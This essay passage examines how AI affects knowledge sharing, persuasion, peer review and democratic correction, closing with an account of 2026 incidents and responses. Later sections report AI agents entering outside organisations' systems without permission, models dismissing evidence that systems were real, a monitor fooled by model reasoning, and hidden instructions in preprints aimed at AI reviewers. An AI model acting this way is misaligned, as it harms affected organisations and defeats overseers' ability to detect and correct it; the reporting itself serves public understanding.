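Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have feared for human knowledge before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. Those fears were mostly wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the current fear of AI. But they concede that an AI system can do the further reasoning that a book, which only stores reasoning, leaves to the reader.

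They suggest testing whether AI advice eventually gets worse in the fields where people rely on it most. This is a good test of their simplified version of the model, in which AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge, but a poor test of the original, whose main version holds the accuracy of the AI's personal advice constant.

### Where the programmers went

The best data on public knowledge come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public and vote on the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily get ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack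 Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent relative to the other sites, and by the end of that period it was down 25 percent.

The often-quoted figure of 25 percent is badly out of date. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the site's own counts. Users asked 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, which is 99.3 percent fewer than in the busiest month of 2014. AI was not the only cause, because newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators and the number of questions was already falling. But the decline sped up, with the annual number falling by 39 percent in the six years to 2022 and by 92 percent in the next three.

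A decline in questions posted online would matter less if only trivial ones had disappeared. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort a sample of questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 53.8 percent, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7 percent. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics where AI systems had many earlier posts to learn from. They conclude that AI has eroded easy knowledge first, while complex and less common knowledge persists.

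That conclusion is too optimistic, because the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If the Python shares held for the whole site, users asked about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022 and 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of nearly 90%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had also found early on that posts received much the same votes as before, so AI was displacing good posts as well as bad ones.

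Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month. This was an encouraging early sign, since programmers seemed to be using the time they had saved to explore. By July 2026, however, the entire site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

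Stack Overflow also tests Robbins's objection, since its most active members answered strangers' questions for years without pay. Yet experts cut their posting about as much as beginners did. Some experts may have posted less because they had no questions left to answer. Older experts may preserve knowledge only while younger people still come to them with questions.

Programmers can still get answers. AI systems became much better at programming while people left Stack Overflow, and they can learn it without much human help because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. The knowledge may also have moved to private conversations and company documents. The main loss so far is the public checking of answers. On Stack Overflow, strangers could vote down a wrong answer and explain why, but in a private chat the only person who sees it is the one who asked, who may not know enough to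 notice the mistake.

### One adviser for everybody

People who get their answers from the same few systems may also start making the same mistakes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a society in which each person starts with an honest but imperfect estimate of some fact. People then repeatedly revise their views by averaging the views of those they talk to, until everyone agrees. The best possible consensus would weight every original estimate equally.

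Social life distorts this even without AI. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and two people from the same group are five times as likely to talk as two from different groups. The majority holds 67 percent of the evidence but ends up with 76 percent of the influence, because its members mostly hear each other. The table applies the paper's formula to the same society with an AI system added, which learns from people's current views and reports a summary back to them. People give the AI 30 percent of the weight each time they revise their views. In each round, the fast system moves 90 percent of the way to current opinion, and the slow one moves 10 percent.

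| | Majority's influence on the final consensus |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every estimate | 67% |
| No AI | 76% |
| AI trained on both groups in proportion, fast retraining | 71% |
| AI trained on both groups in proportion, slow retraining | 68% |
| AI with 85% of its training weight on the majority, fast retraining | 80% |
| AI with 85% of its training weight on the majority, slow retraining | 83% |

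An AI system that updates quickly soon learns from opinions it has already influenced, so it absorbs and reproduces the distortions of social life. A system that updates slowly relies for longer on what people originally thought, which makes it better than the fast system if its training data are balanced but worse if they are lopsided, because its own bias also lasts longer.

In this example, a designer could choose training weights that help, but real designers don't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI. They therefore need weights that work across many possible societies. The paper's main theorem is that almost no weights do so when retraining is fast enough, while a range of weights do when it is slow. Giving extra weight to the minority is also unreliable. If both groups rely on AI equally and only lightly, it helps when segregation is moderate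 but backfires when segregation is very low or very high.

Local systems do better in the model. For example, farmers may have first-hand knowledge of soil, and nurses of hospital wards. If one AI system learns about soil only from farmers, and another learns about wards only from nurses, society learns more about both subjects than it would without AI. A single system that weights its sources the same way on every subject must do worse than the local ones on at least one of them, because soil and wards require different weights.

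The argument for using several AI systems assumes that one system couldn't do the same work, which may not be true. A large language model could learn to give more weight to farmers about soil and to nurses about hospital wards. The argument for slow retraining doesn't depend on this assumption.

There is some experimental evidence that variety among language models helps when they are trained on their own output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then retrained the copies for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model predicted human writing best for the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. The single model's decline was worse when larger models were used, and variety still helped when a tenth of each round's text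 was written by humans. But even the larger models had only 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Leading systems probably have trillions, and their developers can filter out bad text.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked 29 models for the best solution to climate change in 64 different wordings, 50 times each. The versions that companies release, after further training to make them helpful and safe, mentioned a narrower range of solutions than the raw models did, though a model specialised in climate questions kept more of the range. Some narrowing is harmless, since a person who asks for the best solution doesn't need a long list, and some of the missing ideas may be bad. The danger is that a society whose advisers all suggest the same few possibilities will discover fewer problems that it wasn't looking for. A geochemist found out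 how much lead people carried while he was dating rocks, and scientists found the ozone hole where theorists weren't looking.

### Arguing with a machine

AI can also change minds directly, and the first well-known result was hopeful. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

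Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but about a quarter no longer did. Friends and relatives of believers often achieve less, possibly because few of them know the details of a theory well enough to answer it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the method to theories about events still in progress, which is harder because the facts are not yet settled and the model has less information to use.

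*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told some models to argue for the theory and others to argue against it, and allowed them to lie. Both groups of models changed people's beliefs substantially, and those arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. People the AI had misled found it more informative and trusted AI more than people it had corrected did.

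That would not have surprised Mill or Harari, who did not expect the truth to win by itself. But the same experiments offer some reassurance. Arguments against a theory produced more very large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction undid the harm. When the researchers told models to give only accurate information, the models became far worse at spreading the theories. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, almost entirely refused to promote them. So the effect of AI on debate depends heavily on the instructions that companies and their customers give it. But somebody had to supply the corrections, and a person who gets all her information from one dishonest system might never receive one.

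Politics is harder, because a persuader can mislead without lying outright. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. An average conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive setup moved them about 16. Much of the effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasiveness and telling the model to pack its answers with facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference.

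The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average one. People are right to be moved by evidence, but a persuader can exploit this by using a model that makes dozens of claims in ten minutes, too many for a listener to check in that time. Outside an experiment, though, voters would have to be willing to spend ten minutes arguing with a machine, and opposing campaigns would partly cancel each other out.

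Most people consult AI for information, not to have their minds changed. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people used either AI or an ordinary internet search to research political questions. Both groups became more accurate by similar amounts. So a politically neutral AI system seems to help voters about as much as a search engine does, which is useful but not a big change for public debate.

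### Speaking up

AI can help people say what they think. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points.

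The revised statements reflected the majority view but also took account of minority objections, so the method gives dissenters a better hearing than most meetings do. It also works for far more people than a human mediator could. But reaching agreement doesn't necessarily correct errors. The mediator didn't check facts, so a group that shared a mistake would have ended up with a clear and fair statement of it. In 1927, for example, a panel of educated Americans might well have reached a consensus in favour of sterilisation.

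AI can also make speaking up more dangerous. Page recalls that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 57 people. Paying them was very expensive. An AI system could read everybody's messages for a small fraction of the cost. He reports that local unrest in China has been followed by more government purchases of facial recognition. If citizens expect a machine to read whatever they write, many will keep quiet, and the second step of correction will fail even if they have noticed the error.

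Citizens can use the same technology to watch their rulers. Since 2016, Brazilian activists have used a program called Rosie to search politicians' expense claims for suspicious items and publish the results. Few citizens would do that by hand. Whether AI makes it easier to speak up therefore depends largely on who is allowed to use it on whose records, and governments usually have the advantage.

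Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of recent American news articles. They worry that human review could eventually disappear if AI agents produce, judge and organise most knowledge, and they want technical records showing where each claim came from. Such records would help people trace a shared mistake to a single source, though they would be of little use if nobody had the time or skill to follow them.

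### AI in research

Scientists have taken up AI faster than most people, and they publish more as a result. In a December 2025 study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before review, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers' output rose by 24 to 89 percent once they began using language models to write, depending on their field and background. Good prose had also been a rough sign of good work, but this was no longer true of papers written with AI, so reviewers lost one of their quick ways to sort a growing number of papers.

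It is less clear whether AI narrows what scientists study. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in natural science and reported in January 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 percent smaller range of topics, and there was 22 percent less follow-up work in which scientists engaged with each other's results. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of existing data.

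Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the individual gains are probably exaggerated. Most of those papers also used older forms of machine learning, which need large datasets. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who wrote with language models cited a wider range of earlier work, including newer and less famous papers. Language models may therefore broaden what scientists read even if other kinds of AI narrow what they study. The drop in follow-up work is more worrying, because science relies on rivals examining each other's results.

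AI is both helping and harming peer review. Pangram Labs, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for a large machine-learning conference held in 2026. Some authors had already begun to exploit AI reviewers by July 2025, when journalists at Nikkei found 17 preprints containing instructions for AI systems to give a favourable review, hidden from human readers in white or tiny print. If many reviewers use the same model, a trick that works on it could distort all of their reviews.

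AI works better as a critic of human reviews. At the same conference in 2025, organisers randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews and had an AI system suggest improvements where comments were vague or mistaken. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and the revised versions were longer and more informative. Reviewers still had to read the papers and form their own opinions, an effort that Acemoglu and his colleagues fear people will stop making.

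The strongest case for AI is that it can find mistakes nobody has had the patience to look for. In 2024 a widely reported study warned that black plastic kitchen utensils could expose people to nearly the safe limit of a toxic flame retardant. The authors had multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, so the true exposure was about 8 percent of the limit. A Canadian chemist noticed the error after newspapers had told readers to throw away their spatulas. Others then gave the paper to an AI model, which found the mistake almost at once.

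In December 2025 the computer scientist Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look systematically for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. At one conference, the average number of mistakes it found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Even at that rate, if a publisher ran the checker on 10,000 papers and it flagged six mistakes in each, about 10,000 of the 60,000 flags would be wrong, and somebody would have to work out which.

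This kind of checking is far cheaper than the replications in SCORE, and an AI system can also rerun an analysis when researchers have shared their data, though most don't. It can't tell from the text alone whether a result would hold up with new people or new cells. Finding a mistake also doesn't settle what happens next. The correction to the utensil study fixed the arithmetic and stated that the error did not affect the overall conclusion.

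## Whether those in power would still have to listen

Once critics have proved a mistake, somebody with power still has to decide to fix it, and soon enough to undo the harm. Ministers and company directors usually listen at least partly because voters can dismiss them, customers and staff can leave, and an angry population is hard to tax. AI could weaken these reasons even if everyone kept the right to vote and complain.

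The title of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names this danger, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the labour and judgment that institutions depended on. It could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because economies and governments can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

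Elections might depend on the government's need for its citizens' work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government has a revenue of 100 and would gain 10 by cancelling an election, but citizens would respond with a strike that stops a quarter of the revenue from their work. If their work supplies 80 of the 100, the strike would cost the government 20, so it holds the election. If AI supplies most of the revenue and citizens supply only 20, the strike would cost 5, so the government would profit by cancelling. Cancelling becomes profitable once the citizens' share falls below 40. Until then elections go ahead as usual, so nobody would see that they were becoming less secure.

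### The economy, culture and the state

Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and most of them have it because they work. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour had stayed at around 60 percent of American national output for over a century. If AI did the work instead, businesses would serve whoever had the money. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing part of the economy served other purposes. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy.

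The early signs could mislead everyone. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first years of automation and collapse before machines can do every job, so a government that watched wages for a warning would see good news until quite late. Individual firms could do little, because a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the replacement more likely.

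Harmful ideas have also always depended on people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Even what Deutsch calls anti-rational memes needed living people to teach them to children. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an idea could spread widely even if it only harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But the harm was small, and people noticed the problem, so companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

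The argument is most convincing about the state. Governments extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and Ceaușescu fell in 1989 once the Romanian army changed sides. An army of obedient machines would not change sides. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are the closest existing example of governments that can do without their citizens. They have less need to tax people and therefore to bargain with them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

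Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income, would only shift people's dependence from employers to a government that no longer needed them.

### Governments that listen anyway

Pensioners do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet few politicians dare to ignore them, because they vote in large numbers. So people can keep political influence without supplying labour. Norway, the usual national example, found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a democracy, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer depends on its people for either. Kuwait is a closer match. Its elected parliament could question ministers even though oil paid for most of what the government did. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament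 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Comparisons of many countries have given mixed results. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of money that foreign companies had kept. This pattern supports Kulveit and colleagues, since oil income frees a government from its citizens only if the government controls it. However, most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that oil helped to survive, and there is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies.

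Being needed also gives people little power by itself. Jamaican planters depended completely on the labour of slaves and responded to that dependence with violence. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, workers became scarce. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe lords eventually tied peasants to the land more tightly. In Qatar today, migrants do most of the work and have no vote, while the small minority of citizens receive generous benefits. People gain from being indispensable only if they can withhold their work, which requires some legal protection or organisation.

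Kulveit and colleagues therefore probably give labour too much weight compared with law and custom. But even Qatar's rulers need human soldiers and officials, and no state has ever done without both. An established democracy might well keep working long after its citizens' labour had lost its value. The danger would come when an elected government attacked the courts and the press, as many have recently, because its opponents would have fewer ways to stop it.

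### Whether people would accept it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out politics. In them, each change reinforces the next, nothing counteracts the changes, and the public stays passive. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them easier to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. The EU may be better placed to cushion job losses.

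In Jedlička's account, society may split between people whose incomes depend on AI and people whom it has pushed aside. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it, much as a warning about a weak bank can lead a government to rescue it.

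The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how governments might restrain markets, and they recommend tracking warning signs such as the share of major business decisions that AI systems make. But Jedlička is right that people would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict and mostly assume that police equipped with AI could contain a revolt.

It's less clear that they would win. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. The screenwriters did better because studios still needed scripts, and the same strike would achieve much less once studios could manage without writers. People who organise while others still need their work may therefore get protections written into law. But Jedlička concedes that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly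 broke out, and by then others might have little need for the protesters' work.

### The AI failures of 2026

In 2026, companies and governments had a chance to show how well they respond to AI failures while they still needed human workers and voters. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests.

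People were slow to notice the agents' forbidden activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of it in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, the company's investigators made the connection the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

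That admission prompted a second one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching about 141,000 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. It published them on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. No human team could have read so much, and Anthropic might not have looked at all if OpenAI had kept quiet.

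On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that month that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which tests AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining staff may now hesitate to tell outsiders about a problem. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened.

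### Who checked the companies

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as the company's own report. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents were involved, and that METR raised the count to hundreds. The independent investigation improved the public's understanding of what had happened.

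Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet after they had been told they were in a simulation. In September it admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Further experiments suggested that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless. Similar AI systems can also fail as each other's critics. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too that nothing was real.

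Outside testers still depend on the companies' permission. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of another Anthropic document for METR. They relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access for an investigation of the incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information, which is a real improvement but a voluntary one. Scientists could measure the air when countries failed to report that they were breaking the ozone treaty, but outsiders have no comparable way to check what an AI company's models do in private tests, unless the models break into somebody else's system and the victim notices.

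Governments could demand such access, but they can be secretive too. An American executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the arrangement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company that knew a test in detail could train its model to pass it. But without any information, voters and other scientists can't judge whether the tests would catch failures like those of the summer.

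### What anyone decided

The companies acted first. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it added safeguards. Most of this work has since resumed.

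Anthropic took a larger step later in the year when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

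Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go nearly far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because smaller-scale research would continue. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe, which the delay will not resolve.

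No voter took part in this decision, and Amodei could reverse it at any time. His employees probably had more influence. Anthropic mentions that many of them had signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and a company that competes for scarce researchers has to take their views seriously. But Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. As these companies need fewer researchers, the researchers will lose some of their power to object. If so, gradual disempowerment may be starting among the people who build the technology.

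Public authorities moved more slowly. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. But the law exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing, which is when these failures occurred. Supporters of an investigation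 can answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began an inquiry into both companies over the summer. It confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, which CBS News reported were partly about safety incidents. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, Axios reported. No finding had followed by early December.

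Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, complained in September that AI companies settle matters themselves, without democratic oversight, while democrats watch. The inquiries show that this was an overstatement, though they had so far only made the two companies answer questions.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in principle on 30 November, when he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of incidents and independent checks. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Disclosure and independent checks would help with the steps that went badly in 2026. But a promise of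 human control would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because ministers could keep the right to switch off every AI system in the country and still have little reason to listen to anyone who wanted them to use that right.

The companies notified the organisations they had affected and helped them repair the damage. One organisation waited more than half a year because Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. The underlying behaviour is less common now but has not gone away. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Anthropic found that the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These delays were tolerable for everyone because the damage in 2026 was small.

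### How fast that was

The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

| Response | Days later |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts searching its own tests | 2 |
| Anthropic discloses three incidents | 9 |
| Outside investigators report on OpenAI | 36 |
| The European requests for information become public | 85 |
| Anthropic announces its training delay, and Britain proposes an agreement | 132 |
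| The European Commission is still assessing the replies | 138 |

This is quick by historical standards. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and half a century to start removing lead from petrol. But AI systems change while officials study them, which CFCs did not. In August, OpenAI reported that it was still preparing to release its Astra model. By the end of October, mathematicians had spent weeks using it to understand one of the year's most famous proofs.

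Whether a response is fast enough depends on how fast the harm grows. Over 138 days, a harm that doubles every five years grows by about 5 percent, but one that doubles every three months nearly triples. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, the faster-growing harm would reach 256 times its original size.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the second kind of growth will be uncommon. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as hospitals, courts and companies reorganise their work. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they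 consider the most neglected defence.

This is a good reply to people who infer rapid social change from every new test score. It applies well to gradual disempowerment, since a ministry can't come to depend on AI faster than it adopts it. If adoption takes decades, people will have many elections to set limits. But slow changes are also easy to miss, as with leaded petrol, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up adoption. The argument fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because the models involved did their damage inside research laboratories before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

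Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. One way to speed them up is to let AI do more of the investigating and drafting. Anthropic's search of 481 million records suggests how much time that could save. But the slow part of democratic government is often persuading people and hearing objections, and a government that also handed those tasks to AI would speed up people's loss of influence, which it was supposed to prevent.

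Another way is to decide in advance. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall by 7 percent, so nobody has to make that decision during a crash. Governments could similarly require a company to stop training a model that had entered an outside system until independent investigators were satisfied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists several of Amodei's proposals for laws that could support such a rule, including audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Such a rule works only for dangers that somebody has thought of and can detect. Anthropic had never tested its models in a situation quite like the ones in which they went wrong, and its checks before release did not reveal that they might behave so badly.
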